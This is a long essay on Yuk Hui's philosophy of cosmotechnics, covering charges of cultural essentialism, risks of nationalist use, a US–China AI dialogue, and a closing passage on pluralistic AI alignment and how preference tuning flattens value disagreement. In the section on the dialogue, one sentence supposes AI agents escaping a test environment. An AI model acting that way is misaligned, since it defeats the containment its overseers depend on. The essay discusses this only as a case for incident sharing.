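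De Boer accepts that the nation-state no longer suits present technology, but he asks how planetary thinking can be applied in practice and used to distinguish reasonable relations to technology from arbitrary ones. Diplomats would face this question if a government said that its tradition required software that reports disrespectful children to the police. They would have to decide whether this was technodiversity or repression presented as tradition. Hui gives them no test, and his final chapter has few practical proposals from which they could infer one.

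### The US–China dialogue as a test

Hui's proposal can now be compared with a prominent case of AI diplomacy. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The next exchange is due by November. China's statement a day later referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

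Someone trained in Hui's diplomacy would notice the two names. Negotiators who expect a single decisive machine will want to discuss who builds it and who can stop it, while those who see AI as a set of tools for industry may prefer to discuss chips and markets. They could misunderstand each other for months unless somebody asked what each side meant. But the two names are weak evidence that the governments hold different philosophies. Washington said that both sides had agreed to its term, and Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of that term, so each government may just have chosen the wording that suited its audience.

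Hui's own diagnosis also leaves little for such a diplomat to mediate, since he wrote in 2025 that East and West are developing the same plan and the same technology. That similarity makes an incident channel more useful. If an American laboratory reports that its agents got out of a test environment, Chinese engineers who work with similar agents will know what to look for. Countries can also agree on a specific danger without sharing a cosmology, as Xi and Joe Biden did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

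Epistemological diplomacy has more to offer countries that are not part of the negotiations. If the two governments whose companies build most of the strongest models agree on common tests and security rules, other countries will probably have to adopt them. Hui's approach would make it normal to ask what those rules assume about the purpose of AI, and whether a country such as Indonesia could still build a system for a purpose that neither power had considered.

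Hui wants states to diversify technology and also to renounce its most dangerous forms, but the more technology diversifies, the harder it becomes to verify that states have renounced those forms. Inspectors could check a limit on AI training partly because developers use similar chips in large data centres that are hard to hide. If the technology really diverged, a treaty would have to cover machines that inspectors did not know how to recognise.

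## 2020–2026: The charge of cultural essentialism

Diplomats negotiating over traditions of technology would first need to know what each tradition is. Several of Hui's readers doubt that he can describe these traditions without caricature, and suspect him of *essentialism*, which here means treating a culture as a single, lasting whole whose core explains its technology.

The art critic Barry Schwabsky gave a small example in a 2023 conversation with Hui in e-flux. A museum in Seoul had put on an exhibition about the void in Korean art, from ancient times to the present. Schwabsky met one of the artists, who told him that leaving part of a canvas unpainted didn't make the picture about the void. The curators had presumably started with an idea of what is Korean and then found it in the bare canvas.

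Generalising is not the problem in itself. Most Chinese people in 1800 lived off the land, but nobody thinks that farming was the core of being Chinese. Essentialism begins when a writer uses such a core to explain everything else. (Researchers who score a language model against a country's average survey answers risk something similar.)

### Tragedy and landscape

*Technology After Hegemony* (Norton, 2022), a review of Hui's *Art and Cosmotechnics*, directly charges him with cultural essentialism. In the book, Hui contrasts two ways of thinking about opposites. His model for Europe is Greek tragedy. Antigone must either bury her brother, as her family's law requires, or obey the state and leave his body to the animals, and she cannot compromise. His model for China is *shanshui* ("mountain and water") painting, in which opposites continue into each other. Hui calls this logic *xuan*, a Daoist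 term.

Norton thinks Hui's phrasing "seems to fall back on an essentializing understanding of identity". He quotes Hui's statement that each culture has its own cosmology, "a product of its own geography and the imagination of its people", which assumes one cosmology and one people per culture. Norton also notes that Hui at one point treats Europe and the United States as a single entity in art and philosophy. He sees the project as a search for an alternative to both universalism and tribalism, and is not hostile to it. But he had to go back to Hui's first book to find a concrete example of cosmotechnics, the story of the family-tree software, which came from a workshop on web standards.

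The Greek half of the contrast is easy to challenge because Greek schools disagreed about the cosmos. Anyone who speaks of "Greek cosmology" has to say which school they mean. The Stoics, whom Hui discusses in his 2016 book, held that one rational order runs through the cosmos and that people should live in agreement with it, which sounds much like the Chinese half. The Epicureans, who taught in the same city, held that the world is atoms and void, that the gods take no interest in it, and that justice is an agreement among people not to harm one another.

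In writing about China, Hui relies on the French sinologist and philosopher François Jullien. Liu (2023), in *Re-Reading Zhang Taiyan against François Julien*, argues that Jullien falls into cultural essentialism by presenting Chinese thought as unchanging for thousands of years in a homogeneous society. She is criticizing Jullien, and Hui does not always agree with him. At a conference in 2016, where Hui was interpreting, Jullien said that the Chinese had invented a way of thinking to avoid tragedy. Hui was shocked, because people who invent a way to avoid something must already know what it is. This is a good reply because it treats the absence of tragedy as something people did, perhaps for reasons a historian could recover, rather than as a Chinese trait.

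Hui, though, relied on Jullien and the earlier sinologist Marcel Granet for his remark that Chinese thinkers never elaborated on time. But the later Mohists, a school active in the last centuries before the Qin unification of 221 BC, defined duration as what extends over different times, and a circle by equal distances from one centre. Hui could reply that the school died out and left little mark on later thought, but then whatever ended the school, possibly politics, would explain what China lacked.

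### The song about boiling nature

In *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, Hui cites a song that seems to count as evidence against him. The philosopher Hu Shi wrote its words for the Science Society of China, founded in 1915. The singers promise to beat nature and boil it, and to make it push wagons and deliver letters. Hui presents the song as a sign that European naturalism had reached China, where Confucians and Daoists had once drawn meaning from nature.

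But Hu Shi took the song's words about heaven acting with constancy from Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC. Xunzi wrote that heaven does not act for the sake of a good king or against a bad one. He asked why people should sing heaven's praises when they could manage what it provides and use it. The song's next phrase, about extending knowledge and exhausting principle, is neo-Confucian. Hu Shi had studied under John Dewey in New York, so he may have been using old words for a new idea. Even so, the tradition contained an argument for using nature, and Xunzi, a leading Confucian, had rejected the doctrine of resonance between heaven and humans.

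An Amazonian anecdote in the same essay has a similar weakness. In 1928 the writer Henri Michaux arrived by river in Belém do Pará with a young woman from Manaus. When she saw the city's park, she sighed that this was nature at last, which amused Michaux because she was coming from the jungle. Hui uses the story to question the modern idea of nature. But Manaus had an opera house and electric trams by then, so she may have been a city dweller who liked parks.

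### Whose cosmos?

In 2017 Hui complained that globalisation had raised a regional worldview to a supposedly global one. Miedzybłocki (2022), in *Filozoficzny spór globalizmu z lokalnością* ("The philosophical dispute between globalism and locality"), applies this complaint to Hui's own concept of cosmotechnics. Hui mentions Amazonia, India and Japan as places with their own cosmotechnics, but Miedzybłocki argues that the concept depends on *ganying* (resonance), a Confucian and Daoist doctrine. Miedzybłocki concludes that Hui is proposing a new universalism, and that other cultures would need other concepts to describe their own relation to technology.

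A concept can apply outside the culture it came from. English took "taboo" from Tongan, and anthropologists use it to describe people who have never heard of Tonga. Hui's definition of cosmotechnics includes a cosmic order and a moral order but not resonance, and it fits the Cree hunter without relying on Confucian ideas. But the definition does carry over from China the expectation that a people's morality and its picture of the cosmos belong together. It fits the Epicureans badly, because their picture of the cosmos gives no guidance on how to treat a neighbour. Miedzybłocki is therefore half right. Hui is not asking everyone to think like a Confucian, but he does ask how morality and the cosmos are connected in every culture, which is a Confucian question and may be the wrong one for some of them.

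Miedzybłocki adds that there is no single West either. One could equally speak of a French philosophy of technology, a German one and an American one that came out of cybernetics. Hui would probably welcome the extra diversity, but he would lose his main contrast.

### An axe is an axe

Triple Ampersand's *Cosmotechnics & the Multicultural Trap* (2022), by a media theorist, raises nearly the opposite worry. It asks whether cosmotechnics is anything more than multiculturalism with tools added, and does not accuse Hui of essentialism. In Hui's antinomy, technology is universal and also differs from culture to culture, but the same is true of art and myth. Technology differs from them because it has to work. An axe cuts wherever someone swings it, and the essay says that pistols and algorithms also work everywhere. It compares the range of possible technical functions to the electromagnetic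 spectrum, which is the same for everyone, though cultures vary in what they make of it. The practical task would then be to find ways for very different societies to work together on this common ground.

This argument is persuasive about axes but less so about software that organises people, because what counts as working depends on what the designers think they are organising. Hui's best example is the social network. Facebook, Twitter, WeChat and the Russian VKontakte all represent society as a set of individuals, drawn as dots, with lines between them for relationships. An anthropologist might start with groups, since no human being survives infancy alone. On a network built from groups, a person might have an account only as part of a family, a choir or a union. The mathematics would be the same, but people would use the network differently and the firm would have different data to sell.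 The change would be conceptual, which is more than multiculturalists usually ask for.

WeChat, which comes from Shenzhen, counts against Hui's argument. Its designers had as much access to Confucian ideas about family as anyone, yet they built it on the same assumption as Facebook.

### Thick and thin cosmologies

Together, these objections put Hui in a dilemma. He could treat a cosmology as *thick*, meaning that it has enough definite content, and lasts long enough, to shape what people build. To explain anything with it, he would then have to state what Chinese or Greek thought is, and the Stoics, the Mohists and Xunzi would become exceptions to explain away. If he instead treats it as *thin*, meaning loose and open to revision, he does not need to define Chinese thought. But a "Chinese cosmology" that covers both Xunzi and his opponents is compatible with almost any machine, so it does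 not explain why technologies differ.

Hui has described cosmology in both thick and thin terms. In the 2020 interview about Daoist robots, he said that the Greeks saw discontinuity or contradiction where the Chinese saw continuity or harmony, though he introduced a similar summary of Chinese thought with the words "at risk of oversimplification". In the 2016 book, he also drew a causal claim from Mou Zongsan, that a different cosmotechnics developed in China precisely because its thinkers put the noumenon first. Both statements are thick, but he told Schwabsky that a cosmology is a system of knowledge and becomes obsolete, which makes it look much thinner.

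### What Hui replies

Hui has been aware of the charge since the 2016 book. In its notes on method, he criticises sinologists who treat isolated concepts as static categories, because this "unconsciously imposes a sort of cultural essentialism". He instead traces how the relation between *qi* and *dao* changed, and he grants that his generalisations have limits and prejudices. He also says he is not defending cultural purity. He doubts that any technology has an absolute origin, because peoples have always communicated through technics. When he speaks of restoring a unity, he says he means a fit between theory and practice that gives a community's life coherence, which he distinguishes from political or cultural identity.

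In 2023 Hui added that anyone who explains a difference will be accused of essentialising, but that ignoring the differences is no solution. His alternative is *individuation*, Simondon's word for what happens when incompatible elements force a system to reorganise itself. He gives the example of Giuseppe Castiglione, an eighteenth-century Italian who spent half his life in China, became a court painter there and combined European and Chinese ways of painting. Hui also mentions a Japanese pianist who spent ten years of her youth in Poland studying Chopin. He thinks her early education may affect how she plays, but he rejects as "cultural genetics" the view that her birth limits how well she can play. Locality in his sense therefore depends on training and surroundings, and a person can acquire a second one.

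Hui is equally unsentimental about tradition. At the Centre Pompidou, he watched the decolonial thinker Walter Mignolo show a video of an Indigenous man explaining an ancient cosmology at a blackboard. The man's iPhone rang. Hui asked what the phone had to do with the cosmology, and thought there was a problem if it had nothing to do with it. In the essay on the non-modern, Hui says preserving such knowledge is no longer enough, and the task is to conceive a future for it.

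In the same essay, Hui argues against the idea that China or Japan has a modernity of its own. He defines modernity as a break in method and knowledge that began in sixteenth-century Europe, and modernisation as the spread of its results by ships and guns. China modernised, but he doubts that there was a Chinese modernity, and he thinks the search for one easily encourages nationalism. He had already rejected the wartime Kyoto School for a related reason. He uses *non-modern* to describe what resists becoming modern, rather than what is not yet modern.

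He also criticises the philosopher Enrique Dussel, who proposed a *transmodern* world in which cultures that Europe had suppressed would learn from modernity and criticise it from their own standpoints. Hui objects that Dussel left technology out of the theory. Hui doubts that dialogue between cultures can redirect technology, because technology has already transformed everyone who would take part.

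### How far the replies go

These replies answer the crudest form of the charge, that Hui believes in sealed cultures. He admires Castiglione and worries about the iPhone, which is hard to square with that belief. His objection to Dussel is fair, though it applies to his own project too. If technology has transformed everyone, it has also transformed the people who are to reinvent the relation of *qi* and *dao*, who now use WeChat. Hui accepts this in a passage of the 2016 book that Miedzybłocki quotes, where he says that a locality today cannot be isolated and must appropriate the global.

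Hui's disclaimers concern what people can become, so they do not support his thick statements about historical causes. Saying that traditions change does not show that a preference for the noumenon shaped Chinese technology. Calling modernity a European event also does not remove the essentialism from his account of Europe. In the essay, Hui relies conditionally on Heidegger's view that planetary technology completes a specifically Western metaphysics. Yet printing, gunpowder and the compass, which Francis Bacon credited in 1620 with changing the world, all existed in China first.

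Hui fares better on the thin reading. He could say that old cosmologies offer designers questions, such as whether society begins with individuals or groups. This requires no cultural essence, and a Brazilian could take the question from a Chinese text. But technologies would then differ only if people decided to make them differ, so Hui could no longer use a deep Chinese cosmotechnics in the past to argue for technodiversity in the future. This still seems to be the better position, and the essay on the non-modern is close to it when it calls China an example through which to speculate.

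### What would count as evidence

If Hui wants to keep the causal claim, he needs narrower cases. One is the astronomical clock tower that the official Su Song built in Kaifeng around 1090. An emperor had to issue an accurate calendar, because errors suggested that he was out of harmony with heaven. That helps explain why the state paid for the tower, and why its waterwheel turned a celestial globe and an observing instrument at the pace of the stars. A view of the cosmos seems to have shaped the tower's purpose, and therefore its design. But in the fourteenth century Richard of Wallingford, an English abbot, also designed an astronomical clock, with a Christian cosmos in mind. To separate the influence of cosmology from that of astronomy, a historian would have to find differences between the two machines that their makers explained in writing.

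Artisans left few texts, so written explanations of why they built things as they did are rare. Song Yingxing, who published a famous survey of Chinese crafts in 1637, connected those crafts to a theory of the cosmos, as the historian Dagmar Schäfer has shown. But he was a minor official describing how other people made things. His book is good evidence of how an educated man understood kilns and looms, but much weaker evidence of why potters and weavers built them as they did.

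Leroi-Gourhan offers a rival explanation, that tools vary because of accidents of place. The most useful comparison would be between neighbours who share a landscape but not a religion. On Lombok, the island east of Bali, Balinese Hindus and Muslim Sasaks both grow irrigated rice. If the two groups lay out canals and time their planting the same way wherever slope and rainfall match, the terrain is probably the cause. If they differ there, and the differences follow the religious calendar rather than wealth or who once ruled the village, Hui would have a case that doesn't depend on anyone's definition of Chinese thought.

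## 2016–2026: The risk of nationalist use

Nationalists may welcome the idea that each people has a technology rooted in its own cosmos, and a government can use a theory of Chinese thought whether or not historians accept it. Critics who raise this concern may be claiming that cosmotechnics is a nationalist doctrine, that nationalists could use it, or that some already have, and each claim needs different evidence.

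Hui's statements count against calling the doctrine nationalist. In *Philosophy of Technology in China* (Lovink 2017), the longer version of the interview, he says he wrote the 2016 book "not only for China" and that every culture should ask the same question about technology. In a 2020 interview with Dunker, he said that locality need not involve ethnic groups, "Aryan, German, Russian, or whatever", and that he understands it as a system of knowledge. He also criticizes the Chinese Communist Party. Antunes (2023), in *Cosmotécnica, inter-relacionalidade e tianxia*, notes that on Hui's account the Party did almost nothing to rejoin *qi* and *dao*, and cites a Maoist slogan about opening fire on nature.

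Some of his vocabulary is harder to defend. Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, suggested to him in 2020 that cosmotechnics resembles J. G. Herder's idea of a homeland and a people's spirit. Hui agreed, adding that "thinking rooted in the earthy virtue of place is the motor of cosmotechnics", but denied that this means any kind of homecoming. He told Dunker that Herder was the origin of German nationalism but was worth rereading, because Herder thought that people could start from the local without excluding anyone. That is a fair reading of Herder, who was also a cosmopolitan, but an impatient reader can easily overlook the condition that no one be excluded.

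### The 1942 symposium

Hui himself raises the most worrying precedent. In July 1942, seven months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, a Tokyo literary magazine invited thirteen writers, critics, scientists and philosophers to discuss "overcoming modernity". A few, including Nishitani Keiji (1900–1990), who had studied with Heidegger in Freiburg, belonged to the Kyoto School, whose members combined European philosophy with Buddhist ideas such as nothingness.

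Nishitani argued that modern Europe had broken into parts that no longer fitted together. The Reformation had set God far above the world, the new science described a nature indifferent to people, and Renaissance humanism trusted in human powers. Japan had then imported these parts separately. His remedy was a religious practice in which people give up the self and find a freedom he called subjective nothingness. He thought such people could devote themselves to their work for the state, and their state could give up its own selfishness and build a new order in East Asia. His argument about science and religion thus led to a duty to the empire, which he presented as unselfishness.

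Hui thinks Nishitani was mistaken about history and memory. Nishitani regretted that Asia lacked *historicity*, a sense of inheriting a history and having to continue it. Hui takes the complaint seriously, but he told Lovink that he approaches it through Derrida's and Stiegler's criticism of Heidegger. If tools and writing preserve the past, as Stiegler held, then Asia needs a different relation to technics, which neither nothingness nor a national mission can supply.

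One exchange at the symposium supports Hui. The critic Kawakami Tetsutarō said that the spirit had no need to overcome machines, since they were beneath its notice, and the philosopher Shimomura Toratarō replied that the spirit had made them. But Hui's diagnosis better explains the participants' neglect of machines than their support for the empire. The damaging step was to give one nation the task of correcting everyone's modernity, and someone with an excellent theory of writing and memory could still take that step.

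Scholars still argue about how guilty these philosophers were. Parkes (2023), in *The Putative Fascism of the Kyoto School*, objects to a fashion in North American universities for branding Nishitani and others "mere fascist or imperialist ideologues", as if their philosophy were worthless. Maraldo (2021) thinks the controversy is as active as ever, and compares the school's claims of Japanese exceptionalism with American claims today. Hui, who uses the phrase "metaphysical fascism", is closer to the accusers. But if Parkes is right, the precedent should worry Hui more, because even a serious philosopher who was no ideologue would have been able to help justify an empire.

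### Who makes people homeless?

In *Post-Europe* (2024), Hui proposes to think from homelessness, the opposite of Nishitani's national mission. Heidegger had written that homelessness (*Heimatlosigkeit*) was becoming the destiny of the world, and he hoped for some kind of return. In Hui and Stürmer's *Jenseits von West und Ost* ("Beyond West and East"), Hui calls the growth of the extreme right, with its longing for a homeland, the twin of technological globalisation. On this view, nationalists who blame foreign technology for uprooting people are part of the same process.

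In *After Europe, Before the World*, Lee finds this powerful but asks what protects such thinking from becoming ideology. He returns to 1942, when criticism of Western modernity became entangled with Japanese imperialism. He does not accuse Hui of repeating the Kyoto School's politics, and he credits him with refusing to make Asia the successor to Europe. He also notes that Hui sees how a small experience can lead towards this danger. In Hui's discussion of Nishitani, the taste of Japanese rice ties the body to the soil and the soil to the homeland, which leads to "overcoming modernity".

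Lee mainly objects that homelessness can become a metaphor before it has been a material condition. A refugee, a migrant worker and a cosmopolitan philosopher are not homeless in the same way. He asks "who is made homeless, by whom, and through what institutions", and lists border regimes, war, debt and housing speculation among the causes. Hui mentions war and the housing crisis, but Lee thinks he says too little about the powers behind them.

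This objection bears directly on nationalism. People who can no longer afford to live on the street where they grew up will want to know why, and a nationalist party has an answer ready, usually that immigrants are to blame. A philosopher who replies that homelessness is the condition of the age does not challenge that answer, whereas someone who points to a planning law or a landlord at least gives them another explanation, one they can check.

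Lee also argues that "Asia" is itself a political invention. The Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzō declared in 1903 that "Asia is one", and this ideal of solidarity against Western empires later helped to justify Japan's own empire. Simondon's theory of individuation, which Hui borrows, starts from tensions that exist before any finished individual. So Lee thinks Hui cannot consistently start with East and West as finished traditions and then propose a dialogue between them. Lee instead proposes a "new people" formed through shared struggles over technology, labour and migration. He does not say which institutions would hold this people together either, so a version of his question to Hui applies to his own proposal.

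### All under heaven

*Tianxia*, literally "all under heaven", is an old Chinese name for the world as a political order. Under the Zhou dynasty (about 1046–256 BC), the king was the Son of Heaven and granted the lands around him to lords. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang proposes *tianxia* as a model for world government. He treats the whole world as one political unit, so nobody is a foreigner or an enemy, and invites every country to join. But his model also has a hierarchy. In the Zhou version, a leading state kept order for everyone.

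The preface to the French edition of Hui's China book describes how far this language has spread. Frey's *Sketch of a Communist Political Doctrine* quotes a document in which China's State Council Information Office traces the country's foreign aid to the philosophy of "All under Heaven". It also quotes the report of the Communist Party's 2017 congress, which said that the world is shared by all "when the Way prevails". The line is Confucian, and the Way is *dao*, half of Hui's favourite pair of terms. Officials already use the vocabulary that anyone would need to put cosmotechnics to national use.

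Frey also describes a more hard-line version of the idea, held by Jiang Shigong, a legal scholar whom he calls an official interpreter of Xi Jinping's thought. Jiang has introduced Carl Schmitt's work to Chinese readers and provided a theory for Beijing's control of Hong Kong, Hui's home city. He thinks the American-led "World Empire 1.0" is in decline, and wants China to revive its traditional culture while absorbing the skills the West used to build its power. This resembles the plan of the Self-Strengthening reformers, so Hui's account of why they failed also counts against Jiang's plan, whatever Hui's own politics are.

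In the preface, Frey sets Hui against this imperial project and writes that he "doesn't work for any party". Frey is not a neutral witness, since he once belonged to the French radical collective Tiqqun. He also claims that Hui works "for us", meaning people who want to leave the big technical networks and let Europe deindustrialise, though Hui has said that he does not want to refuse modern technology. Frey thus defends Hui's ideas against one political use while putting them to another, which is good evidence that they can be used politically.

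When Dunker asked about Zhao, Hui answered that tianxia was once the cosmotechnics of Chinese government, joining morality to the cosmos and so giving the emperor his right to rule. He said it is no longer possible because China has satellites in orbit and the heavens have become secular. This argument follows from his own theory and works against anyone who wants to restore the old legitimacy. It is weaker against Zhao, whose modern version of tianxia relies on institutions and has little need of a sacred sky.

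Antunes nevertheless argues that Hui's philosophy provides the way to carry out Zhao's project of a world system that overcomes Western modernity. Antunes is a scholar in Brazil, not a Chinese official, and he too wants an alternative to imperial ambition. Yet his sympathetic reading of Hui leads him to join cosmotechnics with tianxia, a combination Hui had rejected three years earlier.

### Dugin's Eurasia

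In Russia, Alexander Dugin uses Schmitt's idea of the great space and his contrast between land and sea powers to argue that Moscow should lead a Eurasian bloc against the United States and its allies. In Dugin's multipolar world, each civilisation would live by its own values. Hui's general objection to Schmitt applies to Dugin's bloc, since a bloc is only a larger state.

Hui's comment to Dunker concerned Heidegger, Dugin's other German source. Hui named Dugin, Marine Le Pen and the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) as those who now care about the local. Dunker said that Dugin, under Heidegger's influence, treats technology as a carrier of Western moral emptiness. Hui replied that Dugin misreads Heidegger, who wanted to transform modern technology rather than resist it. That may be correct, but understanding Heidegger's philosophy does not keep a person from bad politics, since Heidegger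 presumably understood it himself and still joined the Nazi party in 1933.

Three years earlier, Lovink had asked Hui more directly whether he was offering a philosophy of technology to match the world with many centres that China and Vladimir Putin both spoke of. Hui answered that multiculturalists think of such a world by starting with something universal and deriving the differences from it. He prefers to start with the differences and look for what people can come to share, provided that technology is part of the discussion. He would also rather work on time than on space, and he distanced himself from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who pictures societies as bubbles in a foam. Bubbles need walls, and Hui thought the theory "strangely compatible" with the AfD's wish for borders.

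The Kyoto School gives a reason to doubt that preferring history to geography reduces the risk of nationalist use. Four of its members published a series of wartime discussions, *The World-Historical Standpoint and Japan*, in which they focused on time and sought a history that no longer led to Europe. Hui's 2016 book ends by calling for another version of world history. He means something very different by it, but his preference for history over geography does not explain the difference.

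### Gene-edited babies and surveillance

Gardels put the bluntest objection to Hui in the 2020 interview, when he asked what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like and remarked that "its main manifestations seem to be CRISPR babies and the surveillance state". CRISPR is a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited with it when they were embryos.

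Hui answered that cosmotechnics is more than technical activity aimed at conquering nature. Better 5G or a better algorithm for China's social credit system would still belong to the "mono-technological culture of the present". For him, the more fundamental question is whether Chinese thought could change what people count as progress.

He Jiankui's case supports this reply, because nothing about it is especially Daoist. He trained at Rice and Stanford and used a method that American and European laboratories had developed, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

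Surveillance is harder to set aside. In its 2014 plan for social credit, the Chinese government wrote of building a culture of sincerity and carrying forward traditional virtues. Officials were therefore already describing a technical system as the bearer of an inherited moral order, and would only need to add a reference to harmony with heaven to meet Hui's definition of cosmotechnics. Hui could object that the reference would be insincere, or that the system treats people as a resource, but he accepts that the modern West has a cosmotechnics on those same terms. The term therefore covers social credit as well, and does not imply approval.

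### Has anyone used it?

Lee, Frey and Antunes, the critics who come closest to the subject, document no case of a state using cosmotechnics. Lee warns of the danger, and Antunes repeats Hui's view that the Party has not taken up the project. None of the three set out to search ministry papers or party journals, so they may have missed an official citing Hui.

Hui's books circulate in both China and Russia. *Interview with Los Angeles Review of Books “On Technodiversity”*, a page on his website Digital Milieu, announces a translation of *Post-Europe* by Guangxi Normal University Press and an anthology from the Moscow publisher Ad Marginem. Zaitsev, of the European University at St Petersburg, reviewed *Machine and Sovereignty* in *Machines, Spirits, and Planetary Futures* (2025). Chinese university presses work under state supervision, so the translation suggests that the authorities tolerate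 his work, but not that anyone in power acts on it. China's government also did not need a philosophy of cosmotechnics to write its rules on the values that AI systems may express.

### What in the theory would stop it

Hui's premises offer some protection against nationalist use. He holds that China lost the unity of *qi* and *dao*, so no government that accepts his account can consistently cite its phones and cameras as proof of a Chinese cosmotechnics. He also defines locality by knowledge and training that an outsider can acquire, which leaves no basis for using descent to decide who belongs.

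The first of these protections has a serious gap. Hui's account of a unity that foreign gunboats broke and that now awaits repair closely resembles the official Chinese story of a century of humiliation followed by national rejuvenation. A party could accept everything Hui says about its predecessors and offer to make the repair itself. Hui adds that nobody can go back to the old unity, but politicians who promise a revival rarely mean to restore the past exactly.

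Hui's support for plurality does not by itself prevent nationalists from using his ideas. Since the 1970s, Alain de Benoist and others in the French New Right have defended every people's right to be different, and many of their followers conclude that each people should stay in its own country. A world built on that principle could have great technodiversity between countries but none within them.

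Hui also says that locality is not homecoming and that Asia should not replace Europe. These assurances seem sincere, but neither follows from his definition of cosmotechnics, which requires a moral order but does not specify who establishes it or whether the people living under it may refuse it.

Hui could get a better safeguard from his own idea of technodiversity, which isn't limited to relations between states. If it is wrong for one kind of technology to become the only option worldwide, it should also be wrong for a national government to impose one on its provinces, as Indonesia's did on the rice farmers of Bali. Tibetan herders would then have the same complaint against the Chinese government that it has against the United States. Hui would need to add that the herders are free to disagree among themselves and that any of them is free to leave. Those two conditions would make cosmotechnics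 much less useful to a nationalist government.

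## 2004–2026: How alignment research came to treat values as plural

Herders who disagree with their government, and with one another, need political arrangements that accommodate them. Companies that build language models have to design for similar disagreement, because one model answers people with different views on religion, family and government. Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, but the question of whose values a powerful machine should serve is older. One early answer was a procedure for finding out what humanity as a whole would want.

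### What humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred decides on box A, but his *volition* is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out the volition of all humanity and act on it. This volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together.

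The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote. A strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and confused one of 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. (Later in the same essay he demoted some of these rules, and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.)

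Yudkowsky assumed that knowledge and reflection would remove enough disagreement for the machine to have something to act on. He did not assume that everyone already agrees deep down, and he thought it unlikely that a grand unifying theory of morality was waiting to be found. Whether knowledge removes a disagreement depends on what the disagreement is about. Suppose two sisters argue over where their mother should live now that she can't cope alone. If one of them opposes care homes only because she wrongly believes that residents die sooner there, correcting her could end the argument. But more facts may not move her if she thinks daughters owe their mother a place in their own home.

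Yudkowsky applied the idea to a hard case, a team of al-Qaeda programmers cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He thought they might accept extrapolation because they would expect a wiser humanity to embrace Islam. But an atheist could accept it while expecting the opposite. Each would accept the procedure because of a forecast the other rejects, so their agreement might end once they saw the result. Hui would probably object to an earlier step, the condition that people have grown up further together, because it puts all of humanity on one path of learning.

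### Principles that opponents could accept

Gabriel (2020), who works at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could each accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, because reasonable people go on disagreeing about how to live. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it.

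People may already support some of the same principles for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*. One person supports human rights because life is sacred, and another because rights promote welfare. But the principles with the widest support give the least guidance. Most people agree that nobody should be tortured, but that doesn't help a hospital decide what its AI system should prioritize. A right to health care would help more, but fewer people accept it. Gabriel also cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and transparency. Their authors disagreed about what the principles meant, and few of them came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

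Gabriel also considers Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs. He thinks such people would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to be able to control it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off.

Both approaches assume that people are free and equal, and not everyone agrees. A Confucian who thinks that morality begins with what a son owes his father could object that people behind a veil of ignorance are in no position to choose moral rules, because they don't know who their fathers are. Gabriel points out that human rights have Confucian defenders too, but this supports the consensus on rights, not the veil of ignorance.

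Gabriel also doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains a program to collect as much reward as it can, which suits utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the greatest total happiness. It suits rights less well, because a right protects a person even when violating it would raise the total. If he is correct, the training method already favours some values over others. This resembles Hui's view of technology, though Gabriel's argument does not rely on cosmology.

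### How tuning enlarges a majority

Developers shape much of a chatbot's behaviour through *preference tuning*. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and engineers adjust the model to give more answers like the chosen ones. In the classic version, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these choices and scores each answer. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) omits the reward model.

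Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that such methods fit a model to an average preference and treat human variation as noise. A small calculation shows how this can understate disagreement even if the people who choose represent the population perfectly.

Suppose 50 per cent of a population think the widow should live with her family, 30 per cent think she should stay in her own home with paid help, and 20 per cent prefer a care home. Before tuning, the model gives the three answers in the same proportions. RLHF rewards it for popular answers but usually also penalises it for moving far from where it started. The best compromise follows a standard formula, in which a smaller β gives the reward more weight:

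new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Assume that people's choices between any two answers split in proportion to their support, for example 50 to 30. The reward model's scores are then the logarithms of the three shares, apart from a constant that makes no difference. If β is one third, the formula multiplies each share by its own cube, which gives its fourth power:

- family: 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or 87 per cent of the total
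- paid help: 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or 11 per cent
- care home: 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 2 per cent

Nobody in the population has changed their mind, and the reward scores still contain the original split. The model lost that split when the engineers optimised it for high scores. A more representative panel would not, by itself, prevent this.

Sorensen and colleagues found such flattening in models that are now old. They compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of real respondents, using a measure on which zero means an identical spread of answers. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was 0.40 from Japanese respondents before tuning and 0.55 after. Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart, so on this measure the tuned model was about twice as far from the Japanese as the Americans were. The one exception to the pattern was GPT-3 on a personality test.

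### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues also define three things a pluralistic model could do. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still uses their terms. To compare the three, suppose that, after tuning, a model recommends living with family in 90 per cent of its answers, paid help in 8 per cent and a care home in 2 per cent.

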